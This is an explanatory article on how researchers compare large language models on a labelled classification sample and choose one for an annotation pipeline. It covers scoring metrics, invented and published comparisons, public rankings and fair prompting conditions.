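# Comparing Large Language Models on One Labelled Classification Task and Choosing Among Them

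## What happens when several models are compared on one labelled sample?

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a text and assign it to a category. Researchers use them to sort collections too large to read in full, for example scientific abstracts by topic, laws by the risks they cover, or incident reports by the severity of the harm. Many models can do this, but their prices differ widely and they do not all assign the same labels. Researchers therefore often label a small part of the collection by hand, run several models on that part, and use the model whose labels best match their own to label the rest.

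Researchers compare several language models, called candidate models, by scoring each one on the same fixed set of items, the labelled sample. Each item has a reference label, which is the answer that counts as correct and is usually chosen by human coders. The researchers then use the winning model in a pipeline, the full procedure in which the model labels the whole collection and the researchers analyse the labels.

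### What depends on the choice

A July 2026 count of AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three big machine-learning conferences, shows how much can depend on one model. A single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 and put each into one of four classes, one of them AI safety. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class. Safety's share of accepted papers rose roughly 25-fold, from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), with that year's NeurIPS still to come.

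All of these figures are tallies of one model's labels. The makers revised their prompt and published it, along with the code and the model's stated reasoning for every paper. But they report no comparison with other models and no score against human labels.

Another model could have shown a much smaller rise in safety's share of papers, even if it was highly accurate. Suppose the published labels are all correct, and a rival model agrees with them except that it wrongly flags one in every hundred papers outside the safety class. That rival would be about 99% accurate, but it would find about 36 safety papers in 2019 instead of 9, and about 1,109 in 2026 instead of 999. Safety's share would then rise sevenfold, from 1.3% to 9.3%, instead of 25-fold. The difference is large because even a small rate of false alarms greatly inflates the count in a category that starts out nearly empty. The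 count's makers describe the border between safety and neighbouring topics (truthfulness, explainability, fairness) as fuzzy, so one would expect two good models to disagree there.

Other analyses depend more on the order of the categories than on their size. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) set out to map more than 950 laws, standards and similar documents by the AI risks they cover. Preliminary results published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a partner in the work, showed governance failure among the best-covered risks and AI welfare among the least covered. The other partner, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, has since warned that the model's labels tend to overstate coverage wherever a document contains governance-related language. If the pilot had the same bias, that may partly explain why governance failure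 ranked so high, and a candidate model without that bias might have ranked another risk first.

### The procedure

The work begins with a codebook, which lists the categories, defines each one, and gives rules for difficult cases. Some topics have no existing definition to copy. ETO, an observatory that tracks research fields, had to write its own definition of AI safety research because the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories.

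The first draft of a codebook usually needs revision once it is applied to real items. In *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation*, Laato, Schroderus and colleagues (2026) wanted to classify a very long list of hobbies and organisations, drawn from archived interviews with Finnish families whom the Second World War had displaced from Karelia. They wanted to classify each one by type, usual group size, how regularly people took part and how much physical effort it took. Two domain experts and two machine-learning specialists labelled five successive batches of 50 names and revised the codebook after each batch. Labelling real items led them to rules such as keeping administrative bodies separate from party politics and choosing "cannot be determined" over a guess.

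Once the codebook is settled, the researchers draw a sample from the collection, have several people label it, and combine their labels into one reference label for each item. Laato and colleagues had all four annotators label the same 200 names and accepted a label when at least two of the four had chosen it. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), a test of models that classify reports of harm from AI systems, two reviewers judged each incident separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, studied how papers on language technology report their human evaluations. They trained their coders for three weeks, with ten practice papers, one-on-one feedback and then five more papers, and still ended at 73% agreement. Because reference labels depend on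 human judgement, a model can lose points for disagreeing with a coder who was wrong.

Careful teams split the labelled items into a development set and a held-out test set. They use the development set to write and revise prompts or choose among models, and use the test set only after every choice has been made, to score the chosen model. Laato and colleagues put 50 of their 200 names into the development set and kept 150 for the test.

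Next, every candidate model labels the sample. Each receives a prompt containing the codebook's definitions, the item and instructions on the form of the answer, and returns a label that a program can read. Mei and colleagues split their codebook into five blocks of questions, sent each block separately, checked the format of the answers automatically and repeated the whole extraction up to two more times when the check failed. With some prompts that Laato and colleagues tried, the model needed almost two attempts per item on average to return a valid answer. The researchers are therefore scoring a configuration, which includes the prompt, the settings and the rules for handling output, rather than the model alone. In the Karelian study, Mistral-Large scored 74.6 with all four questions in one prompt and 73.6 with one question per prompt. That one-point difference is not much smaller than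 the 1.6 points that separated Mistral-Large from the runner-up.

Finally, the researchers score each configuration, choose one, and use it to label the remaining data. In the Karelian case, the team first tested the original prompt on the 150 held-out names, where it scored 72.7. The human annotators averaged 78.6 when the team scored each one against the other three. The team then labelled the remaining 60,647 distinct names with a pipeline that differed from the winning configuration. It ran Mistral-Large with seven different prompts and took a majority vote, which required 424,529 queries.

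### How researchers choose in practice

Published selections tend to be small. The table sets out four recent ones.

| Source | Material for the pipeline | Candidate models | Labelled sample | Top scorer | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, with MIT | More than 950 AI governance documents | 5 | 6 documents, 6 reviewers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None in the announcement |
| Mei and colleagues | Papers that use human evaluation, from a corpus of 1,891 | 3 | 26 papers | "GPT-4o-mini-2025-04-16" | None for the losing models |
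| Laato and colleagues | 60,647 names of hobbies and organisations | 6 | 50 names | Mistral-Large | 74.6, against 73.0 for Llama 3.3 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Reports in the AI Incident Database | 8 | 10 incidents, 2 reviewers | Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 | Agreement on five separate classifications |

The item counts slightly understate the evidence, because each of the 26 papers came with dozens of codebook questions and each Karelian name with four. But answers about the same paper are likely to share the same difficulties, so asking more questions about six documents doesn't make up for having only six. With ten incidents, a single changed label moves a model's score by ten percentage points, so the incident team treated differences of one or two incidents as noise and looked for models that did well across all five classifications. The Karelian team published the scores of all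 six models, which ranged from 62.5 to 74.6, so readers can see that the top two were nearly level.

Mei and colleagues, by contrast, report which model came first in their study of human evaluation but not its margin. It is also unclear which model won. The appendix calls it "GPT-4o-mini-2025-04-16", but that date belongs to a different OpenAI model, o4-mini, and elsewhere the appendix says GPT-4o. The 26 papers may not have been fully held out either. The appendix describes them as a held-out set, but the main text describes refining the prompt on a set of 26 papers. As a safeguard, Mei and colleagues scored the chosen model on 125 further papers and reported its labels only for the questions on which its accuracy there exceeded 75%.

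Since its pilot, the governance mapping has grown into the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which covers more than 1,000 documents. The Initiative describes a systematic validation study as still under way. Labelling the collection first and validating later is understandable when the tool costs little to run and people want the map, but it means the project has relied heavily on the six-document comparison.

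Researchers sometimes choose a model to fit their budget. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and switched to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it became clear how many papers there were. About 30% of the labels come from Opus and 70% from Sonnet. The switch may well be harmless, but without a sample that both models labelled, nobody can tell whether a difference between two groups of papers comes from the papers or from the models.

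### An invented example

Reports of real model selections seldom give enough detail to recompute the results, so this example is invented. Suppose a team wants to find the AI safety papers in a large collection of machine-learning abstracts. It draws 200 abstracts at random, and human coders label 40 as about AI safety and 160 as not. This gives a prevalence (the share of items that truly belong to the category) of 20%. Five candidate models, A to E, then label the same 200 abstracts.

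A model's answer on an abstract can turn out in four ways. A true positive (TP) is a safety abstract that the model flags as safety. A miss, or false negative (FN), is a safety abstract that it fails to flag. A false alarm, or false positive (FP), is an abstract on some other topic that it flags anyway, and a true negative (TN) is one that it rightly leaves alone. These are the invented results for the two leading models:

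| Invented data | True positives | Misses | False alarms | True negatives | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 26 | 14 | 10 | 150 | 176 (88%) |
| Model B | 36 | 4 | 24 | 136 | 172 (86%) |

Model C gets 171 right (85.5%), D gets 170 (85%) and E gets 168 (84%). The whole field spans eight abstracts.

A paired comparison goes through the sample item by item to show whether two models fail on the same abstracts, which totals like these do not show. In the invented data, A and B are both right on 162 abstracts and both wrong on 14. Only A is right on another 14, and only B on another 10. A's entire lead of four abstracts comes from these 24 discordant items, on which one model is right and the other wrong. A statistical test is needed to judge whether 14 against 10 is more than luck.

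B finds ten more safety abstracts than A does, and B alone is right on exactly ten abstracts, so all ten must be about safety. The 14 on which A alone is right must all be about other topics, because any safety abstract among them would reduce B's lead below ten. B therefore flags every abstract that A flags, plus 24 more, of which 10 are about safety and 14 are not. The two models seem to rank the abstracts in much the same way, with B using a lower threshold for labelling an abstract as safety.

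### The basic scores

Accuracy is the share of all items that the model labels correctly:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items

Accuracy is 176/200, or 0.88, for A and 172/200, or 0.86, for B. When each item has exactly one label, some researchers, including the incident team, call this exact match. Accuracy can be misleading when the category is rare. A program that labelled all 200 abstracts "not safety" would have an accuracy of 0.80 without finding a single safety paper.

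Two other scores look only at the category of interest. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Model A flags 36 abstracts, 26 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.72. It finds 26 of the 40 safety abstracts, for a recall of 0.65. Model B flags 60, 36 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.60, but it finds 36 of the 40, for a recall of 0.90. Flagging more abstracts usually raises recall and lowers precision, as it does for B compared with A.

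F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would. In terms of the counts it comes to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

which is 52/76, or 0.68, for A and 72/100, or 0.72, for B. True negatives do not appear in the formula, so a model earns nothing for leaving obviously irrelevant abstracts alone. The Karelian scores of 74.6 and 73.0 are F1 scores in percentage form, averaged over the four questions.

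Macro-F1 weights every category equally, so the 40 safety abstracts count for as much as the 160 others. The researcher computes F1 once with safety as the category of interest and once with "not safety", then averages the two scores. For "not safety", A has an F1 of 300/324, or 0.926, and B has 272/300, or 0.907. Averaging these with the F1 scores for safety gives a macro-F1 of 0.805 for A and 0.813 for B.

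Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by accident. If *p* is the observed agreement (here the same as accuracy) and *e* is the agreement to expect by chance, then

kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The calculation of *e* assumes that the model and the coders assign labels independently, each at their usual rates. The coders use the safety label for 20% of abstracts and Model A uses it for 18%. By chance, they would therefore agree on "safety" 0.20 × 0.18 = 3.6% of the time and on "not safety" 0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6% of the time, so *e* is 0.036 + 0.656 = 0.692. A's kappa is (0.88 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or 0.61. Model B uses the safety label for 30% of abstracts, which lowers *e* to 0.62 and gives a kappa of 0.63.

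A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The program that always answers "not safety" gets exactly 0, even though its accuracy is 80%. Kappa can also be negative. When the incident team asked eight models to place incidents in the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, four of them scored below zero with the first version of the prompt. That team used a weighted kappa, which suits categories with a natural order because it penalizes mistaking a 1 for a 4 much more than mistaking a 2 for a 3.

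| Invented data | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.880 | 0.860 | A |
| Precision | 0.722 | 0.600 | A |
| Recall | 0.650 | 0.900 | B |
| F1 | 0.684 | 0.720 | B |
| Macro-F1 | 0.805 | 0.813 | B |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.610 | 0.632 | B |

A team that ranks by accuracy picks A and a team that ranks by F1 picks B, from the same answers on the same 200 abstracts, because the two scores weigh misses and false alarms differently. If a team used the winner's flags to estimate the share of safety papers in the sample, it would get 18% with A and 30% with B, while the coders' figure is 20%. A comes close partly by luck, since its 14 misses and 10 false alarms nearly cancel out. If the team wanted a reading list of safety papers, A would leave out more than a third of them and B would leave out a tenth.

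## Can a public ranking or another study's winner settle the choice?

Building a labelled sample takes time, and others have already tested most of the models a team might consider. The team could therefore skip its own comparison and choose the top model in a public ranking or the winner of a published study on a similar task.

### The case for borrowing a result

Public rankings are free, regularly add new models, and use more test items than most teams can label. Three of the four published selections described earlier used fewer than 30 documents, while SWE-bench Verified, a public test of programming skill, has 500 tasks and scores for 173 models. Some rankings are closer to annotation work. *TextClass Benchmark* (González-Bustamante, 2024) sets up a standing leaderboard for text classification in the social sciences. The leaderboard rates models in each domain and then combines the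 ratings into one overall score.

A ranking helps a team only if the models would rank in roughly the same order on the team's own task. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

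Some public tests agree closely. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found a tau of 0.85 between two reasoning tests, which means they put more than nine pairs of models in ten in the same order, ignoring ties. *CoEval* (2026) found an average tau of only 0.19 when it ranked six models in four domains, including code explanation and maths word problems. That is agreement on about six pairs in ten, compared with five by chance. The model that came first overall was best in only one of the four domains. But *CoEval* used a panel of language models as judges instead of human labels, so the low figure may partly reflect noisy judging. Even a ranking that suits the task may not have a single winner. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), several models share the leading tier on 12 of the 14 public benchmarks.

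### Six models on four political-text tasks

In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model that performs best on one annotation task also performs best on the next. They compared six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on four political science tasks. Every model ran on the same hardware with the same prompt templates and the same 4-bit quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The researchers also froze the codebooks before they began, so no model benefited from later revisions.

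In the approval task, the models rated on a five-point scale how far 1,110 contributions to EU Council debates supported the proposal. In the psychological distance task, they decided whether 1,037 sentences from European Parliament speeches mentioned environmental damage and, if so, whether it was specific and close to home. They also judged whether 420 newspaper excerpts gave a positive or negative picture of the US economy, and sorted 4,165 New Zealand parliamentary speeches into eight policy topics. The table gives macro-F1, with accuracy in brackets, for a plain prompt without examples.

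| Model (billions of parameters) | Approval | Psychological distance | Economic sentiment | Policy topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70) | **0.434** (0.473) | 0.490 (0.848) | 0.488 (0.740) | 0.146 (0.431) |
| Qwen 3 (32) | 0.419 (0.461) | **0.720** (0.925) | 0.721 (0.726) | 0.304 (0.507) |
| DeepSeek R1 (70) | 0.357 (0.414) | 0.393 (0.948) | **0.735** (0.743) | 0.234 (0.496) |
| GPT OSS (20) | 0.427 (0.477) | 0.699 (0.935) | 0.700 (0.719) | **0.359** (0.496) |
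| Gemma 3 (27) | 0.378 (0.413) | 0.678 (0.893) | 0.714 (0.729) | 0.169 (0.448) |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 0.380 (0.403) | 0.687 (0.941) | 0.365 (0.733) | 0.175 (0.413) |

A different model has the highest F1 on each task. Three of the four leads are tiny (0.007, 0.014 and 0.021), and McLaren and colleagues ran each configuration once, without confidence intervals, so a second run might well produce other leaders. The low scores are better evidence against choosing a model because it won on another task. Llama 3.1 has the highest F1 on approval but the lowest on policy topics, where it got 43% of speeches right and Qwen 3 got 51%.

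Some of the low F1 scores probably come from malformed answers rather than misclassified texts. On economic sentiment, Qwen 2.5's accuracy is about 73%, close to that of the other five models, but its F1 is only half of DeepSeek's. F1 could not be that low at that accuracy if there were only two categories of these sizes. Most likely, the scoring software treated a few unexpected answers as extra categories, gave each an F1 of zero and included them in the average. (Two categories at 0.73 and two at zero average 0.365, which is exactly Qwen 2.5's score.) On psychological distance, DeepSeek R1 has the highest accuracy but the lowest F1, probably for the same reason. Ranking the models by accuracy instead of F1 changes the leader on three of the four tasks. A published winner may therefore rank first because of how the study scored the models and handled their output, and another team may do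 both differently.

In the same table, two all-round models stay close to the leader. GPT OSS is never more than 0.035 behind in F1, and Qwen 3 is never more than 0.055 behind. A model that does well on average over several tasks looks like a safer choice for a new task than the winner of any single one.

Size is a poor guide to quality here. GPT OSS has the best average F1 and the fewest parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Within the Gemma 3 family, the 12-billion-parameter version averages 0.50 and the 27-billion version 0.48. The DeepSeek R1 family averages 0.40 at 8 billion parameters, 0.18 at 14 billion and 0.43 at 70 billion. Average accuracy hardly changes between the 8- and 14-billion versions, so malformed answers may again explain much of the drop in F1. McLaren and colleagues also found that those two versions are built on different underlying models, Llama and Qwen,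 which the names in their download tool did not show.

A model's size doesn't predict its energy use either. DeepSeek R1 used about twenty times as much energy as Llama 3.1 with the same number of parameters. The largest Gemma 3 used less than the smallest DeepSeek R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

McLaren and colleagues then tried two widely recommended prompting techniques. A persona prompt tells the model that it is an expert political scientist, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks it to reason step by step before answering. Both techniques helped in some cases and hurt in others. On psychological distance, chain-of-thought raised Llama 3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.64, while the persona cut it to 0.23. The same persona raised DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.68 to 0.74. On economic sentiment, chain-of-thought lowered DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.71 to 0.47, although its accuracy fell by only one percentage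 point. Adding the codebook's examples to the plain prompt changed which model ranked first on two of the four tasks. A team that adopts another study's model but writes its own prompt is therefore using an untested configuration.

### A steadier leader among older models

*Comparing Large Language Models for Text Classification*, by Michael Heseltine of the University of Amsterdam, offers some support for a general winner. Heseltine tested 32 models on a range of tasks and text types, in seven languages and ten country contexts. Performance varied considerably, but OpenAI's GPT-4 did relatively well on every task. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 matched or beat it on some tasks. Many smaller open models did poorly on complex tasks and on languages other than English.

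Heseltine's earlier version, which compared 12 models, also found GPT-4 to be the all-round favourite, so the result held when the comparison grew to 32 models. That suggests that the top choice is somewhat stable when one model is well ahead of most others. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and several companies now sell better models. Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 language tasks in 2025, and no single model was consistently best, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026).

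### Current models

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 recent language models on 18 classification tasks with at most 500 items each. Six models ranked first by macro-F1 on at least one task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash led on seven, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on four, Gemini 3.1 Pro on three, Gemini Flash-Lite on two, and Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one each. Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive model tested, led on none. It trailed the task leader by four points on average and cost $7.90 per thousand items, compared with $0.86 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

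The top models now score close together. The median lead over the runner-up was a little under one point, and on ten of the 18 tasks it was smaller. These samples are too small to resolve such gaps. When Ibrahim and Zaki put a 95% confidence interval around a gap of 2.1 points on one task, it ran from 5.9 points in one direction to 1.8 in the other. Many of the 18 first places are therefore near ties.

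How widely the models' scores vary depends on the task. On spotting misinformation, all 19 models scored within about five points of one another, so almost any of them would have been good enough. On semantic change, which concerns shifts in what words mean, scores ranged from 59.8 to 84.9.

In these results, a researcher who used Gemini 3.8 Flash for everything would have finished 1.6 points behind the task leader on average, and 5.4 points behind at worst. Choosing the winner of a single task and using it for the others would have been riskier. Claude Sonnet 5 won on humour but was 14 points behind the leader on emotion, and Gemini Flash-Lite won on misinformation but was almost 18 points behind on one of the persuasion tasks. The comparison somewhat favours Gemini 3.8 Flash, because its strong overall record comes from these same 18 tasks. All 18 also use public datasets older than the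 models, so some models may have been trained on the answers.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine English-language tasks, such as tagging parts of speech in eighteenth-century letters and finding the dictionary form of Old English words. The best accuracy was around 95% or higher on eight of the nine. On one task, which sorts clauses such as "speaking to reporters" into three grammatical types, the best run disagreed with six of 318 reference labels. Tichý and colleagues rechecked the reference labels and found two mistakes and 15 debatable cases, so the task can no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

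Weaker models did well on some of these tasks and badly on others. Qwen3.8 27B, which runs on ordinary consumer hardware, scored above 90% on the clause task and came within 2.5 points of the leader on parts of speech. But it scored 61% on deciding whether ambiguous Old English nouns were singular or plural, against about 98% for the best model. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 32% on modernising old spellings, where most models exceeded 97%, because it often returned a label such as "no_change" instead of the word.

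Tichý and colleagues rank the Gemini models first overall, but that ranking is partly an estimate, because they ran fewer than half of the model-task pairs and used a regression to fill in the rest. Because of the price, they tested Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only on the smallest task, classifying 115 uses of the word "like". Both ranked below the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Why winners fail to transfer

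Two tasks with the same name may define their categories differently. In one of their tasks, Tichý and colleagues had models correct prepositions in the speech of Spanish learners of English. The human annotator changed "a tour in the centre of Europe" to "a tour around the centre of Europe", but the best model tended to leave such phrases alone because native speakers use them. A stricter model might have matched this annotator better, and the best model might have scored even higher with a more lenient annotator. The same problem arises with AI safety research, which has no agreed definition. A model's high score under someone else's definition is therefore weak evidence of how well it will classify borderline papers under a team's own.

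Changing the type of text can reorder the models even when the concept stays much the same. Ibrahim and Zaki included two tasks on political ideology. Gemini Flash-Lite came first on short passages from books, two points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. On whole media documents, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first and Flash-Lite was 13 points behind. The difficulty of the task also affects which models do best. Puschmann and Meyer (2026) compared five classifiers on three news-coding tasks, using 36,320 human coding decisions as the standard. Simple, efficient models did well at identifying political content and classifying issues, but large language models were better at detecting an article's stance towards climate policy.

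A ranking or another study's result may also not hold for texts in other languages, since most of the evidence on current models comes from English. Ibrahim and Zaki used only English texts, as did Tichý and colleagues. Heseltine found that many small open models struggled in other languages, although newer small models may have improved.

Models change faster than the studies that compare them. The best model in Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison beat GPT-4's 2023 score on 16 of 18 tasks. Their list of models, drawn up in September 2026, lacks Gemini 4 Argon, which had the top score on learners' prepositions in the study Tichý and colleagues published in November. Companies also retire old models, so a published winner may no longer be available.

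### Using rankings to draw up a shortlist

A ranking is still useful for deciding which models to test. Suppose a team had shortlisted the three models with the most first places in Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The shortlist would have included the leader on 14 of the 18 tasks, and a model within 1.6 points of the leader on the other four. This shortlist is based on the same results used to judge it, so one drawn from a general ranking would probably do somewhat worse. But the comparison suggests that a team loses little by testing three or four strong models instead of twenty, provided that it does test them.

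A shortlist drawn only from the top of a ranking tends to leave out cheap models that may be good enough. The models that Tichý and colleagues ran ranged in estimated price from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label, and labelling a corpus of 100 million words at the higher price would cost $28 million. The cheapest was Jev, a "decision model" that picks from a fixed list of answers and writes no text. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, Jev trailed the best language model on most tasks, by a median of 11.6 points, but scored highest of all at recognising features of Indian English. Rankings of chatbots also leave out small classifiers that researchers train on labelled examples. A RoBERTa model trained this way for a 2023 study still beats the best 2026 model without such training on 9 of the 17 tasks where a comparison is possible. A team with plenty of labelled examples should consider adding a small trained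 classifier to its shortlist.

Results on a similar task are a better starting point than a general ranking. Tichý and colleagues publish their results so that a researcher with a new tagging problem can look up which models did well on a similar one and how much they cost. They warn against reading the collected results as a general leaderboard.

The software behind the comparison, dhAIBench, has been released so that researchers can run it on their own data. The user supplies a table of items, written instructions and a set of reference labels that the program withholds from the models. The program sends the items one at a time, collects a label and a stated confidence for each, and reports accuracy, macro-F1, cost and the agreement between repeated runs. It can then use the chosen model to label the rest of the collection.

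Users can also attach a validator, a small program that checks each answer against a list of permitted ones and prompts the model again if the answer isn't on it. On the Old English dictionary task, a validator raised accuracy in all 13 runs that used it, by a median of 6.5 percentage points. That is larger than most gaps between leading models in these studies, so a team may gain more from adding a validator than from switching to a model one place higher in a ranking.

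McLaren and colleagues recommend that a team first settle its hardware, budget and timetable, then shortlist two or three model families that fit those constraints and run them with a plain prompt on a hand-coded sample. They think a few hundred documents, spread across the categories, will usually be enough.

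## What must be held equal for the comparison to be fair?

A team with a shortlist still has to decide how to run the models. A comparison can be unfair even when every model gets the same file and the same prompt, because a prompt, a length limit or a rule for unreadable answers can help one model and hurt another. Careful researchers also disagree about what fairness requires.

### Identical conditions or equal effort

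A fair comparison can mean that every model works under identical conditions, or that the team tries equally hard to find good conditions for each one. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) describe a test with one fixed prompt as model-centric and a test that tunes the prompt for each model as application-centric.

*S*(*M*, *P*) is the score of model *M* with prompt *P* on the labelled sample. Under identical conditions, the team uses one prompt *P*₀ for every model and picks the model with the highest *S*(*M*, *P*₀). Under equal effort, the team first searches for a good prompt *P*ₘ for each model, using labelled items outside the sample, and then picks the model with the highest *S*(*M*, *P*ₘ).

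The case for identical conditions is that any difference in score beyond chance then comes from how the models respond to that prompt. The test is also cheap to run, other researchers can repeat it, and it needs no extra labels for tuning. Identical conditions also keep the codebook's definitions the same for every model. Software that rewrites a prompt to raise the score may widen or narrow a definition, so two models could end up applying different versions of the same category.

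The case for equal effort is that no prompt suits every model equally, and nobody would knowingly deploy a model with a prompt it handles badly. Sadjoli and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on extracting data from delivery notes. One scored 24.6% with the shared prompt, sometimes returning "null" instead of the data, and 73.1% with a prompt tuned to it. A company that saw only the lower score would have concluded that the model could not read delivery notes.

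The two approaches can produce different winners. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of prompting six models on seven benchmarks. The ranking changed on five of the seven when each model got its best prompt. The table shows results on three of the benchmarks for the two strongest models overall, OpenAI's o3 Mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

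| Benchmark | Same plain prompt | Each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning in many subjects) | o3 Mini 77.1, Claude 76.3 | Claude 80.6, o3 Mini 78.4 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini 34.0, Claude 21.0 | Claude 35.3, o3 Mini 34.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | o3 Mini 57.6, Claude 57.0 | o3 Mini 68.4, Claude 64.1 |

The leads on MMLU-Pro are within the margin of error, which is about three points on each score, but the 13-point lead that vanished on MedCalc-Bench is outside it. That lead probably reflected prompting much more than medical ability, because o3 Mini reasons before it answers without being told to, and the plain prompt did not ask Claude to do so. Across all the models and benchmarks, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score from 61.4 to 66.2, and automatic prompt optimisers raised it only to 66.3. Aali and colleagues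 tuned the prompts on separate data, but they picked each model's best prompt by its test score, which slightly inflates every model's result.

Newer models show the same effect. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 on chess puzzles before prompt optimisation and above both afterwards. The whole study, with eight models and 141 optimisation runs, cost about $800. The best optimiser differed between models, so even running the same one on every candidate does not quite equalise effort.

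On simple classification, the two approaches may give similar results. Sadjoli and colleagues had five models sort 158 requests to a digital assistant into three categories. Tuning changed no model's score by more than three requests, and the ranking barely changed (Kendall's tau 0.95). Before tuning, two models tied for first with 140 correct answers; afterwards, one of them led by one request. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test of 15 models for the German public sector, the effect of the prompt was about a seventh as large as the differences between models.

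Testing models under identical conditions shows which one does best with a given prompt. A team choosing a pipeline usually wants to know which model would serve it best after the work it is willing to do, so it needs to put equal effort into each one. A practical compromise is to keep the items, definitions, categories and reference labels the same for every model, because these make up the task. The team can then adapt formatting instructions, reasoning settings and length limits to each model, provided that every model gets the same number of attempts and the same development items.

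### Items and input text

Every candidate should label the same items from the same text. Some software can cut off the end of a long document to fit a model's limit without anyone noticing. Ibrahim and Zaki had to shorten inputs for two small open systems that reject long prompts, one of which accepted only 1,536 tokens (words and pieces of words). If the software cuts the last pages of a law, the model will miss any category that appears only there. That result is fair only if the pipeline would also cut the text in actual use.

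If a model skips items, its average covers a different and perhaps easier sample than the other models' averages. The team can count the skipped items as failures or compare all the models on only the items that every model completed.

### Prompts and examples

Suppose the team in the invented example revises its prompt ten times while reading Model A's mistakes, then sends the final version to all five models. The comparison may favour A, because the prompt was revised only in response to A's mistakes. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that a prompt tuned for one model is not the best one for another, and that the best templates don't carry over even within a model family.

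*One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows that uneven effort on prompts can distort a ranking of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare them. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults changed the ranking. A developer who reports the score from whichever prompt worked best can cause this without meaning to.

The simplest remedy is to write the prompt from the codebook before any model labels anything, much as McLaren and colleagues froze their codebooks in advance. If the team later wants to revise the prompt, it can either study the errors of all the models together or give each model its own prompt and the same number of revisions.

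Worked examples in the prompt can also change how the models rank. On a set of maths word problems, Sadjoli and colleagues compared a shared prompt without examples to one with randomly chosen examples. The model that ranked first without examples ranked fourth of five with them. On a multiple-choice science test, examples raised one model's score from 66.4% to 97.4% and changed the other four models' scores by at most two points. The scoring program for that test accepted only a letter that followed the word "Answer:", so the examples probably taught the model the required format rather than science.

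Examples in a prompt also indicate where the category boundaries lie, so a team that gives them to one model should offer them to all. The examples should come from the development set, because a model has an advantage on any test item whose label appears in its prompt.

### One item per call or many

A team can send each abstract in a separate request or pack many into one, which saves money because the instructions are sent only once. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested how this choice affects four models. The test used 790 references, 93 of which belonged in the review they were taken from, a review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Every model got the same untuned prompt and the same randomly ordered list, in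 batches of 1 to 790, with ten runs at each batch size.

The table gives sensitivity, also called recall, and specificity, the share of irrelevant items that the model correctly rejects (TN / (TN + FP)).

| Model | Sensitivity, batches of 100 | Sensitivity, batches of 200 | Specificity, batches of 100 | Largest batch completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | at least 0.99 | 0.95 | 790 |
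| GPT-5 mini | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 400 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.98 | 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 400 |

GPT-5 mini finds more of the relevant references than Gemini 2.5 Flash in batches of 100, and fewer in batches of 200. In batches of 400 it finds fewer than half. A comparison at a single batch size would not have shown this reversal.

Sending one reference at a time also affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst that way, with a sensitivity of 0.85, missing about 14 of the 93 references. The prompt may be part of the reason. It instructed the models to include any paper from a study they had already included, and the 93 references came from only 53 trials. A model given one reference per call cannot follow that instruction, so the same prompt set a slightly different task at each batch size.

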